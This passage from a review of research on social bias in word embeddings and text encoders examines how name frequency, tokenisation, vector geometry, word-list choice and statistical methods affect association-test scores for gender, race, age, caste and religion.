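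Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, used whole job advertisements as targets. Twenty advertisements had "agentic" wording, such as "competitive" and "decisive", and twenty had "communal" wording, such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The attributes were the usual eight male and eight female terms. In embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, the agentic advertisements lay closer to the male terms than the communal ones did. For job titles alone, d was 1.42 in Gemma and 1.45 in Qwen3, and for full descriptions it was at least 1.01 in both.

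These scores probably overstate the contrast between ordinary advertisements. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, had a language model draft the texts around words from each theme, then checked that the texts contained no words from the opposite theme. The job titles also refer to different kinds of work, such as "Regional Director" and "Patient Care Coordinator", so part of the effect may come from the occupations rather than the style.

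Kitahara and Yamaguchi also asked six chat models how strongly they would recommend each job to a male or a female candidate. The models recommended agentic jobs to women less strongly than communal ones, and the gap remained when the models were given only the job description. When they were given only the title, the gap was no longer significant, even though titles had produced d values above 1.4 in the embeddings. The chat models and the embedding models are different systems, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the embedding scores indirect evidence.

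Uriot ran a small search experiment with one embedding model, UAE-Large-V1, using five sentences about senior military officers. Each sentence was written in three versions, about a woman, a man and a person of unspecified gender. For a query about high-ranking army personnel, each male version ranked above its female counterpart. But the top ten results included three men and three women, so the effect on a user would depend on how many results the search engine displayed. Someone who saw only the first two would find an officer of unspecified gender and a man. Adding to the query that the person's gender was not known moved the female versions to the top.

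### Age

Age is almost absent from this work. OpenAI's statement does not mention it. Chuthamsatid and colleagues tested gender and race, while De Lange and colleagues and Kitahara and Yamaguchi ran their association tests only on gender. Rakivnenko and colleagues list age among the subjects others should study.

Uriot's audit compares about 30 character traits with terms for old people, such as "pensioner" and "grandmother", and for young people, such as "teenager" and "student". It puts each trait in a text that ends with a sentence such as "This person's character trait is stubborn", then measures the share of traits that lie closer to the expected age group. The share ranged from 0.48 to 0.96, and in nine of the 19 models it was significantly above one half at the 5 per cent level. In seven of those nine, adding "This person's age is unknown" did not remove the imbalance.

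Some of these associations are part of what the words mean. The traits expected for old people include "senile" and "old-fashioned", and the age terms include "ancient" and "modern". A good embedding should place "old-fashioned" closer to "ancient" than to "modern". "Stubborn" and "inept with technology" are better evidence of a stereotype, but the published shares combine all the traits.

Uriot found that models ranked higher on MTEB, a standard benchmark of embedding quality, show stronger associations across gender, age and wealth (a correlation of 0.77). Better models may absorb more stereotypes, but they should also be better at recognising that "senile" describes old people, which could raise their association scores too. Uriot similarly suggests that the general language models in the sample may score low only because they miss subtle relationships between words.

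Uriot's test also differs from the one Caliskan and colleagues ran on GloVe and Google ran on its encoder. Its lists mix flattering traits of old age, such as "wise" and "knowledgeable", with unflattering ones, so a high share doesn't mean that a model associates old people with anything unpleasant. None of these audits repeats the original comparison of names like Tiffany and Ethel with pleasant and unpleasant words.

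## What names stand for: region, ethnicity, age and rarity

Most association tests for race and age use first names to represent the groups. This is realistic because a first name is often the only hint of someone's background in a résumé or a message. But a name also hints at sex, decade of birth, religion and social class, and some names occur far more often than others in the text a model learns from. If two lists of names get different scores, any of these differences could be the cause.

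A famous person can also affect what a model associates with a name. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) found that language models can link "Donald" to Trump, and that the models' completions of "Donald is a" were often more negative than average. In a list of eight names, one such name carries an eighth of the weight in the average.

### Finding groups of names without preset lists

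Researchers normally decide in advance which groups to compare, but Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that finds the groups itself. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, they gave it more than 6,000 first names from American Social Security records and an embedding such as word2vec.

1. The program removes names that are mainly words for something else, such as "May" and "Virginia", and sorts the rest into 12 clusters with similar vectors.
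2. It sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 topics, such as food or occupations, in the same way.
3. Within each topic, it assigns every word to the nearest cluster of names. For each cluster it then keeps the three words with the highest value of (X − μ) · (w − A). Here X is the average vector of the cluster's names, μ the average over all clusters, w the word's vector and A the average vector of the topic.
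4. It rotates all the word vectors together at random, leaves the names where they are, and picks the best words again. The p-value is the share of 10,000 rotations that give an association at least as strong.

A rotation preserves how the words relate to each other but destroys any relationship between the words and the names. The program picks new words after each rotation, so the p-value accounts for selecting the strongest associations. A further correction keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5 per cent.

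The program has no information about the people with these names. Swinger and colleagues looked up their demographics afterwards. The table shows six of the 12 clusters in word2vec.

| Typical names | Female | Mean birth year | Largest racial groups | Some associated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janice, Jeanette, Mattie | 98% | 1968 | 84% White, 8% Black | homemaker, grandkids, baking |
| Kayla, Carsyn, Aislynn | 78% | 1993 | 95% White, 2% Black | freshman, classmate, snowboarder |
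| Marquisha, Latisha, Takiyah | 89% | 1978 | 48% Black, 47% White | niece, civil rights, caseworkers |
| Dashaun, Jamell, Demetrius | 5% | 1984 | 59% White, 32% Black | aggravated robbery, cab driver, cornerback |
| Miguel, Deisy, Violeta | 56% | 1986 | 70% Hispanic, 21% White | tortillas, undocumented, interpreter |
| Keith, Gabe, Alfred | 4% | 1976 | 86% White, 6% Black | buddy, beer, retired |

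The clusters around Janice and Kayla are both mostly female and White, but their average birth years are 25 years apart, and their associated words differ accordingly. So word2vec contains information about age, although it failed the standard age test. The table also shows that names correspond only loosely to race, since even the cluster around Marquisha and Latisha is 47 per cent White.

To check whether the associations match human stereotypes, Swinger and colleagues asked American crowd workers which group of names society would link with each set of three words. The workers chose from about eight groups on average, and their most common answer agreed with the program 65 per cent of the time. But only 37 per cent of applicants knew the names well enough to pass the entrance test, so the result describes people familiar with the names. GloVe had the largest number of statistically significant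 associations (442, against 235 for word2vec) but the lowest agreement with the workers (48 per cent, against 72 for word2vec), so such associations do not always match stereotypes that people recognise.

Deleting the names from a text would not remove these associations. In word2vec, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 such combinations, and in 99 per cent of them the words associated with the same cluster of names also matched each other. A college sport listed on an anonymous résumé could therefore affect how well the résumé matches a job.

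The method misses groups without distinctive first names. No cluster captured Asian Americans, even with more clusters, but one appeared when the program used surnames such as Yu, Feng and Nakamura.

### Rare names and split names

*Unmasking the Mask* (2021) reports that "James" occurs 491,860 times, "Carl" 73,431 times, "Tyrone" 10,382 times and "Jamal" 6,292 times in Wikipedia and a collection of books, the kinds of text BERT learned from. "James" is also a surname, which inflates its count, but the difference is still very large.

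Rarity also affects how a model represents a name. GloVe has no vector for a word that hardly appears in its training text. BERT and most later models keep a fixed vocabulary of common words and word pieces, and assemble everything else from the pieces. Such a model might split "Lashelle" into "lash" and "elle", and would then start from two vectors learned mostly from other words.

In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) measured both effects for 3,757 American first names. They labeled each name with the sex and racial group most common among its bearers. The table shows the median number of times the names occur in Wikipedia and the share of names that BERT and Google's T5 model keep as a single token.

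| Group | Median occurrences | Whole in BERT | Whole in T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 61.9% | 32.8% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56.3% | 21.9% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33.1% | 19.8% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 32.9% | 11.9% |
| White women | 5,968 | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 21.8% | 19.9% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8.1% | 2.7% |

Black men and Black women differ much more in how common their names are than Black and White men do. A list of African American names that includes both men and women therefore mixes fairly common names with very rare ones. This is consistent with the original test, in which two-thirds of the names missing from GloVe were women's.

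Wolfe and Caliskan then asked whether rarer names have worse associations. They scored each non-White name with the Single-Category WEAT, using pleasant and unpleasant words, and compared the ranking by score with the ranking by frequency. In BERT the rank correlation was 0.492, so rarer names tended to be more strongly associated with unpleasant words.

That figure comes from the 25-word lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. With the eight-word lists, BERT's correlation was -0.021. T5 had a weak correlation on the short lists (0.229) and almost none on the long ones (0.020), and all the correlations in GPT-2 and XLNet were between -0.14 and 0.02. Rarity therefore correlates with unpleasantness only for some combinations of model and word list. Even in BERT, the correlation may partly reflect what people write about those with rare names, because the comparison covers Asian, Black and Hispanic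 names together.

BERT showed the reverse pattern for gender. The more common a woman's name, the more BERT associated it with family rather than career (-0.553). A model needs many examples of a name to learn a stereotype about it, so more text about a group does not by itself produce fairer vectors.

The vectors of rare names also change less with context. Wolfe and Caliskan collected 1,000 Reddit comments containing "Taylor" and replaced the name with each of the others, turning "I saw Taylor last week" into "I saw Latisha last week". In all four models, the vectors of rare names varied less from comment to comment, with rank correlations between -0.52 and -0.76. Wolfe and Caliskan took this as a sign that the models had overfitted rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts seen in training. They also relied on a second measure, which tracked how far a name's vector moves from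 its starting point inside the model. But Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a coding error in that measure, and its correlation with frequency disappeared after the correction. This weakens the evidence that overfitting is the reason the vectors of rare names vary less.

Language models usually split rare names into several pieces, so the effects of rarity and splitting are hard to separate. In *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, Haozhe An (2025) tested how language models judge people in short social scenes and found that both the group a name suggests and the way the model splits the name contribute to unequal treatment.

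### Anti-Black associations across American cities

If association scores measure prejudice in a text, they should be higher where people are more prejudiced. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, tested this on 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Most areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding from scratch, so the researchers first trained word2vec on a mixture of tweets from all areas, then continued training separately for each area on 500,000 of its own tweets. They ran WEAT on each embedding, with the usual regional names and pleasant and unpleasant words, and averaged the results of five such rounds.

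The table shows how strongly the WEAT scores were related to five measures of racial attitudes and segregation. The figures without controls are ordinary correlations. The other columns show the relationship after controlling for other differences between the areas. An asterisk marks significance at the 0.05 level.

| Measure | No controls | Frequency of Black names | Black share of residents | Poverty, education, population and region |
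|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23* | 0.06 | 0.12* | 0.22* |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.10 | 0.16* | 0.14* |
| Racial resentment | -0.19* | -0.05 | -0.09 | -0.10* |
| Opposition to affirmative action | -0.23* | -0.08 | -0.12 | -0.18* |
| Residential segregation | -0.19* | -0.12 | -0.12 | -0.12* |

The first two rows appear to support WEAT, and its relationship with the IAT survives many standard controls, but that relationship nearly vanishes once van Loon and colleagues account for how often Black names occur relative to White ones in an area's tweets. For the other three measures, the relationship is the reverse of what WEAT should show even before any controls, with higher WEAT scores in areas with less resentment and less segregation.

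Their explanation is based on word frequency. Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and word embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name therefore ends up closer to negative words, regardless of what people write about those who have it. In places where few Black people live, Black names are rare on Twitter, so WEAT measures the most "bias" there. Average IAT scores may also be higher in those places, partly because fewer of the people taking the test are Black.

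Van Loon and colleagues say that name frequency explains every one of the correlations, which slightly overstates their results. The coefficient for segregation is -0.12 with both the standard controls and the control for name frequency, although it is significant only with the standard controls. The explanation is convincing for the IAT, where the coefficient falls by about three-quarters. The study compares areas, so it doesn't show how much of GloVe's overall score for regional names comes from rarity.

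### Gender scores in shuffled text

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, isolated the effect of word frequency by randomly shuffling all the words in the English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so "nurse" was no more likely to occur near "she" than its frequency would predict. A measure of stereotypes should therefore detect none in the shuffled text.

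Researchers trained GloVe and word2vec on five shuffled versions of a text and measured how much closer each word was to standard female or male terms. In both embeddings, common words were closer to the male terms, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words were closer to the female terms in GloVe and slightly closer to the male terms in word2vec. The patterns were similar in the unshuffled text.

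Valentini and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in frequency between the male and female terms. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, while "hers" occurs only 5,706 times. If an embedding places frequent words together, common words will end up nearer to "he".

This offers another explanation for the male lean that Caliskan found among the most frequent words in common word embeddings. Some of that lean may reflect how people write about men, but shuffled text produces a lean in the same direction. Outsiders cannot shuffle a commercial encoder's training text, so it is unclear whether the male lean in some newer models has the same origin.

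Valentini and colleagues also tried a measure that uses no vectors. It is the logarithm of a word's probability near female terms divided by its probability near male terms:

log [ P(word | female terms) / P(word | male terms) ]

In the shuffled text this measure leaned slightly male at every frequency, but did not change systematically between common and rare words. It counts only direct neighbours, which is a disadvantage because an embedding can connect "midwife" with "she" through other words they both occur with, even if the two rarely appear together.

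### Young and old names

The standard age test compares eight young people's names (Tiffany, Michelle, Cindy, Kristy, Brad, Eric, Joey and Billy) with eight old people's names (Ethel, Bernice, Gertrude, Agnes, Cecil, Wilbert, Mortimer and Edgar). Each list has four women's and four men's names, but the lists are not matched for frequency, since "Michelle" and "Eric" are much more common in modern text than "Wilbert" and "Mortimer".

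Lists like these also go out of date. Michelle was one of the most popular names for American girls around 1970, so many Michelles are now in their fifties. The cluster of names around Kayla and Carsyn would be a better choice today, but its average birth year is 1993, so even these people are now in their thirties on average. Most people called Ethel or Mortimer have died, and newer text uses these names mainly for historical or fictional figures. A current encoder's score on the original lists may therefore reflect associations with old-fashioned names more than with old people.

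The result of the age test also depends heavily on how the embedding is trained. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) trained several embeddings on the same Wikipedia text. On age, GloVe scored 1.17, word2vec 0.09 and fastText, which also uses parts of words, -0.61. Only GloVe's score was significant. On the three tests of regional names, GloVe again scored high, from 1.16 to 1.40, while the other two scored slightly below zero. On career and family, all three scored between 1.75 and 1.83.

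Caliskan and colleagues found a similar difference between GloVe and word2vec in 2017, but their two embeddings came from different texts. When both methods use the same text, the size and content of the corpus cannot explain the difference. The scores for age and regional names depend on the training method in a way that the career score does not, possibly because the methods treat rare words differently.

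Even a high score on age is harder to interpret than it seems. In *ML-EAT*, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) split the standard test into three levels. The first is the usual effect size. The second scores each target list separately by applying the Single-Category WEAT to the list's average. The third gives the average cosines between each target list and each attribute list. The table shows some GloVe results, with an asterisk marking scores that are significant at the second level.

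| Test | Usual d | Target list | Separate score | Cosine with pleasant or career words | Cosine with unpleasant or family words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.21 | Young people's names | 1.09* | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| | | Old people's names | 0.94* | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Career, family | 1.81 | Male names | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| | | Female names | -1.39* | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Regional names (IAT) | 1.40 | European American names | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
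| | | African American names | -0.31 | -0.01 | 0.00 |
| Regional names (résumés, short lists) | 1.28 | European American names | 1.12* | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| | | African American names | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

In GloVe, the names on both age lists are associated more with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. The d of 1.21 means that this association is stronger for young people's names, so it would be wrong to report that GloVe associates old people with unpleasantness. The same caution applies to USE-DAN's score on this test.

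The career test also has a large d, but almost all of it comes from the women's names, which are much closer to family words than to career words. Men's names are about equally close to both. Of the ten standard tests, only the harmless ones on flowers and instruments have the pattern people tend to imagine, with one list significantly closer to pleasant words and the other significantly closer to unpleasant words.

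African American names have cosines close to zero with both pleasant and unpleasant words. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the training text contained too little about them, which fits the evidence on rarity. The old people's names also have lower cosines with both kinds of words than the young people's names. If names in general are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, any list of names with weakly learned vectors will look less pleasant, even if nobody has written anything bad about people with those names.

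Age also interacts with gender, which a test with equal numbers of men's and women's names cannot detect. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that online images and videos show women as younger than men across occupations and social roles. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Make-up and photo filters might explain the pattern in pictures, so the researchers also looked for it in text, using nine language models trained on sources such as Reddit, Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Words about youth were much more closely tied to women, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

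GloVe's gender associations for occupations closely matched labour statistics, but the association here contradicts the available statistic. The study also tested behaviour by having ChatGPT write about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations under men's and women's names. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger on average, according to the publisher's summary on Nature Asia.

### Names outside the United States

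Lauscher and Glavaš made XWEAT, a multilingual version of the tests, by translating the word lists into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish and having native speakers correct the translations. They left the American names unchanged. Most of these names were missing from the vocabularies of the embeddings in the other languages, so they had to drop the three tests of regional names and the age test for those languages.

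The career test remained usable because names like Paul and Lisa appear in all seven Wikipedias. Its scores were high in every language, from 1.59 in German to 1.87 in Russian. But a Turkish embedding learns the vector for "Paul" mostly from articles about foreigners, so the Turkish score of 1.85 is weak evidence of how Turkish writers describe Turkish men and women. The tests that use ordinary words for men and women gave much less consistent results. In Turkish, science was associated with men (1.72) and mathematics with women (-0.88), while in German neither score was significant.

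*Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to 24 languages, including Hindi, Thai, Tagalog and Sorani Kurdish. Its collection, WEATHub, omits the regional names because the contrast between European and African Americans has little relevance in most of these languages. It also omits the age test, because the researchers considered old and young people's names too vague a category to use in other languages. As a result, neither collection tests age in any language other than English. Native speakers could build equivalent lists from local birth records, but translating English names such as "Gertrude" would not produce them.

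WEATHub's translators also added five words of their own to each category, such as chamomile and rose hip for flowers in Danish. These additions can change the result. In German, gender bias was significant with Google's translations, but not with human translations that included the added words and both grammatical genders.

In India, surnames often reveal more than first names because they can indicate caste or religion. Swinger and colleagues used caste as an example of a bias that an American researcher might never think to test. WEATHub includes tests of caste and religion for seven languages used in India.

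In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) applied such tests to training data. Their company, Krutrim, had used language models to generate 540 billion tokens of text in ten Indian languages. To check the Hindi text, they trained fastText embeddings on samples in different styles and ran WEAT with lists of 18 to 20 terms for caste, religion, race, gender and region. Effect sizes for caste ranged from 0.56 to 1.09. For religion, where the lists contrast Hindu and Muslim terms, they reached 1.39 in blog posts and 1.73 in how-to guides. Regional and linguistic bias was weaker, and it was reversed in translated text.

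The synthetic text may still be less biased than its sources. For religion in Hindi, d was 1.43 in the original web pages and 1.14 in the textbook-style text generated from them. However, the same style scores about 1.3 elsewhere in the paper, so the size of the improvement depends on the sample. Manoj and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias directly by replacing about 20 stereotyped passages per term with ones that reversed the stereotype, for example by linking Islam with positive words and Hinduism with negative ones. The effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29, but retraining the embedding on the same text might produce a change that small.

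## What else moves the score: geometry, word lists and statistics

Rare names can distort an association score, as van Loon and colleagues found in tweets from American cities. The geometry of the vectors, the choice of words and the method of calculating significance can also change a score, even if the embedding stays the same.

### Crowded vectors

In some models, nearly all vectors point in almost the same direction, which researchers call anisotropy. Ono and colleagues took 2,000 random vectors from each of seven models and computed the cosine for every pair. The average was 0.997 in GPT-2, where any two words look almost identical, and 0.192 in GloVe.

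A few directions, those in which the vectors vary most, distort WEAT because they dominate the cosine and often have little to do with meaning. A high average cosine doesn't distort WEAT by itself, because d doesn't change when a shift or rescaling affects all the words equally.

Suppose that, if only meaning counted, three names in list X would have s-values of 0.03, 0.01 and -0.01, and three names in list Y would have 0.01, -0.01 and -0.03. This gives a d of 1.04. A dominant direction can change it in several ways:

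- It adds 0.04 to the first name in each list and subtracts 0.04 from the second. The gap between the lists stays the same, but the spread more than doubles, and d falls to 0.45.
- It adds 0.04 to every name in X and nothing to Y. The gap triples, and d rises to 1.76.
- It subtracts 0.04 from every name in X. The association reverses, and d is -1.04.

### Whitening

Ono and colleagues try to remove this distortion with a transformation called ZCA whitening.

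1. Embed up to 100,000 samples from a collection of Wikipedia articles. The samples are single words for GloVe and word2vec, and sentences for the other models.
2. Compute the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.
3. Replace the vector x of each word in the test with z = Σ^(-1/2) (x − μ).
4. Run WEAT on the new vectors.

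Subtracting μ removes what all the vectors share, and multiplying by Σ^(-1/2) makes their variance equal in every direction. If the vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one principal direction and 0.1 along another, both become 1. Many transformations equalize the variance, but ZCA moves the vectors least. After whitening, the average cosine between random vectors was between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models.

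The models were a small version of GloVe, word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), GPT-2 and two SimCSE sentence encoders, which are versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained further to push the vectors of different sentences apart. For all models except GloVe and word2vec, the researchers averaged each word's vectors from up to 20 sentences. The table shows d before and after whitening, with an asterisk for significance at 0.05.

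| Model | Average cosine | Regional names (test 3) | Regional names (test 4) | Regional names (test 5) | Career, family | Mathematics, arts | Science, arts | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.95* → 0.24 | 1.32* → 0.81* | 1.32* → 0.81* | 1.72* → 1.63* | 1.28* → 1.27* | 1.09* → 0.94* | 0.75 → 0.39 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.67* → 0.22 | 1.31* → 0.78* | 1.31* → 0.78* | 1.89* → 1.81* | 0.97* → 0.09 | 1.14* → 0.59 | 0.72 → 0.33 |
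| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 1.24* → 0.57* | 0.94* → -0.33 | 0.91* → -0.27 | 0.30 → 0.59 | -0.58 → 0.69 | -0.54 → 0.81 | 1.25* → 1.15* |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.55* → -0.30 | 1.19* → 0.31 | 1.18* → 0.41 | 0.99* → 1.21* | 1.54* → 1.51* | 0.48 → 1.15* | 1.45* → 1.00* |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.48* → 0.60* | 0.32 → 0.51 | 0.24 → 0.54 | 1.44* → 1.17* | 0.03 → 0.68 | -0.28 → 0.50 | 1.17* → 1.00* |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.386 | 0.50* → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.43 | 0.22 → 0.46 | 1.55* → 1.12* | 0.47 → 1.18* | 0.59 → 0.98* | -0.07 → 0.09 |
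| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 0.475 | 0.73* → 0.93* | 0.86* → 1.07* | 0.65* → 1.04* | 1.61* → 0.99* | 0.10 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.70 | 0.49 → 0.92* |

Across all ten tests and seven models, whitening changed whether 22 of the 70 results (31 per cent) were significant. Twelve lost significance and ten gained it, so the models did not look much less biased overall. The other 48 results count as "stable", but 16 of those were never significant.

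The results for regional names changed most. Eight of the twelve results that lost significance came from these tests, including all three for BERT. But the scores rose in RoBERTa and in the SimCSE encoder built on it, so whitening doesn't simply erase the association. The career test held up best, staying significant in every model except GPT-2, where it wasn't significant before whitening either. On age, GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa kept high scores, while GloVe, word2vec and the BERT-based SimCSE encoder showed no significant association before or after whitening.

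Tests 4 and 5 use different pleasant and unpleasant words, yet their unwhitened scores are identical in GloVe and in word2vec. The word2vec score on test 5 is 1.31, while Caliskan and her co-authors got 0.72 with Google's word2vec vectors. The program may have used the same attribute words for both tests, in which case two of the eight losses are duplicates. The unwhitened word2vec score for age is 0.72, compared with -0.08 in the earlier work, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

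### Does whitening make the scores more accurate?

A working measure should score flowers as more pleasant than insects, and musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons, so these harmless tests offer one check. Whitening raised the number of significant results on them from 10 to 13 out of 14. In GPT-2, the score for instruments and weapons changed from -0.87 to 1.05, which is good evidence that the model's original cosines were unreliable. But in the RoBERTa-based SimCSE encoder, the same score fell from 1.47 to 0.15, so whitening can also hide an association that is almost certainly there.

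Ono and colleagues also compared cosines with people's ratings of how similar two words or sentences are. The table shows the rank correlations before and after whitening.

| Model | Word pairs (WordSim-353) | Word pairs (SimLex-999) | Sentence pairs (STS-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.297 → 0.380 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.441 → 0.469 | 0.707 → 0.684 |
| GPT-2 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
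| BERT | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| RoBERTa | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.536 → 0.545 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.436 → 0.407 | 0.845 → 0.811 |

Whitening helped GPT-2 greatly and improved the word scores of GloVe, BERT and RoBERTa. It had no significant effect on the SimCSE encoders' word scores and slightly worsened their results on sentences, which are what developers use them for. The vectors in word2vec were the least crowded, so whitening had little to correct, and the fall in word2vec's mathematics score from 0.97 to 0.09 is hard to interpret as the removal of an error. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the vectors barely vary, so it may amplify noise.

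For a search engine that ranks documents by ordinary cosines, the unwhitened score is closer to what users experience, because any distortion in the cosines also affects the rankings. The whitened score is more useful for studying what a model has learned about a group. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting both. They used a single reference collection and did not test how much the results depend on it.

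Another remedy is to keep the vectors unchanged but replace the cosine with a different measure. *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context* (Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan, 2023) trains a classifier to find the direction that best separates pleasant from unpleasant words, then measures how far other words lie along it. In the top layer of the language model GPT-Neo, this measure correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, compared with 0.56 for cosines.

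The choice of measure affects the score even in GloVe. Azarpanah and Farhadloo (2021), in *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings*, reran the ten tests with three kinds of distance in place of cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line length between two vectors, and Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each dimension. Mahalanobis distance resembles whitening because it adjusts for how the attribute words vary. The table shows some of the GloVe results, with asterisks marking those that are significant.

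| Test | Cosine | Euclidean | Manhattan | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.50* | 1.52* | 1.50* | 1.53* |
| Regional names (test 3) | 1.41* | 1.37* | 0.82* | 0.57 |
| Career, family | 1.81* | 1.80* | 1.78* | 1.17* |
| Age | 1.21* | 1.26* | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The flower score is nearly the same with every measure, but the scores for regional names and age fall by more than half. Nine of the ten tests were significant with cosines and three with Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis results are less certain because each covariance matrix covers 300 dimensions but comes from a short list of attribute words and their synonyms.

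### Does WEAT overestimate bias?

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. They first prove that a word with no gender association in the text can appear closer to "male" or to "female" merely because one of these attribute words is more common. In GloVe and word2vec, the dot product of two vectors reflects how often the words occur together, but cosine similarity divides it by the vectors' lengths, which depend on how common each word is.

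Suppose the vector for "table" has length 3 and a dot product of 6 with both "male" (length 5) and "female" (length 4). The cosines are 6/15 = 0.40 and 6/12 = 0.50, so "table" seems to lean female by 0.10. If "lamp" also has length 3 but a dot product of 3 with both words, it leans female by only 0.05. WEAT would score "lamp" as more male than "table", although neither word is more associated with one gender than the other.

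The problem should be small for gender, because words such as "man" and "woman" have roughly similar frequencies. Nobody matched the pleasant and unpleasant words by frequency, so the tests of regional names and age are more vulnerable to this problem. The proof assumes an embedding that fits its training statistics perfectly. It shows only that an error can occur, and a difference in frequency could hide a real association as easily as exaggerate bias.

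The second proof shows that when each target list has only one word, d is always 2 or -2, however small the gap between the two words, because the standard deviation is always half that gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to get contradictory results. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had a d of 2 and a p-value of 0.

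The p-value is 0 because the published formula uses a strict inequality; counting ties would make it 0.5. With longer lists, d is not guaranteed to be extreme. The example is therefore weak evidence against a score of 1.41 from 64 names, but it shows that two reasonable-looking pairs of gender words can give conflicting results.

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a different score, the relational inner product association (RIPA). With one pair of gender words, it is

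RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

This measure gives the position of w along the line from y to x, without dividing by the length of w, x or y. Researchers can calculate a counterpart directly from word counts, and comparing the two shows whether an embedding exaggerates associations in its training text. In word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, 200 neutral words had an average gender association of 0.119, practically the same as in the text (0.125). For 68 stereotyped words, the average rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors, and the association of "nurse" with female rose from 0.190 to 1.047. This is probably because an embedding also connects words that share contexts without occurring together. So even if WEAT overstates some associations, embeddings can still amplify stereotypes.

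### A score of zero with biased words

WEAT can also miss bias. In *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove that d can be zero even if individual words lean strongly towards one group. Suppose each target list contains one job that leans male by 0.10 and one that leans female by 0.10. Both lists average zero, so d is zero, although all four jobs are gendered.

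The formula also does not detect a skew that all the target words share. An earlier draft, *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), illustrates this with "secretary" and "engineer". If both are closer to "he" than to "she" by the same amount, WEAT finds no difference between them, and d is undefined because the spread of their scores is zero. *The SAME score* (2022) proposes an alternative measure and describes WEAT's d as insensitive to such a skew.

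A higher d does not always mean a clearer separation between stereotypically male and female jobs. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, Schröder and colleagues found a lower d for a short list of job titles in which the two groups separated completely than for a longer list in which they overlapped slightly. This can happen because d also depends on how much the jobs vary within each list. If some male jobs lean only slightly male and others very strongly, the wide spread lowers d, even if no female job comes close to any of them.

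Researchers sometimes compare the s-values of single words across models instead of using d, but Schröder and colleagues prove that these values have no common scale. The largest possible s is the distance between the averages of the two attribute lists, after scaling every vector to length 1, and this distance varies by model. They report distances from 0.198 to 5.206 for gender terms in ten models. The top figure is impossible under their definition, which allows at most 2, so they may have skipped the scaling. The proof doesn't depend on these figures, and it supports the paper's conclusion that WEAT can confirm a bias but can't measure its severity.

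### The choice of words

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 well-known papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work on bias, and many gave no reason for the words on their lists.

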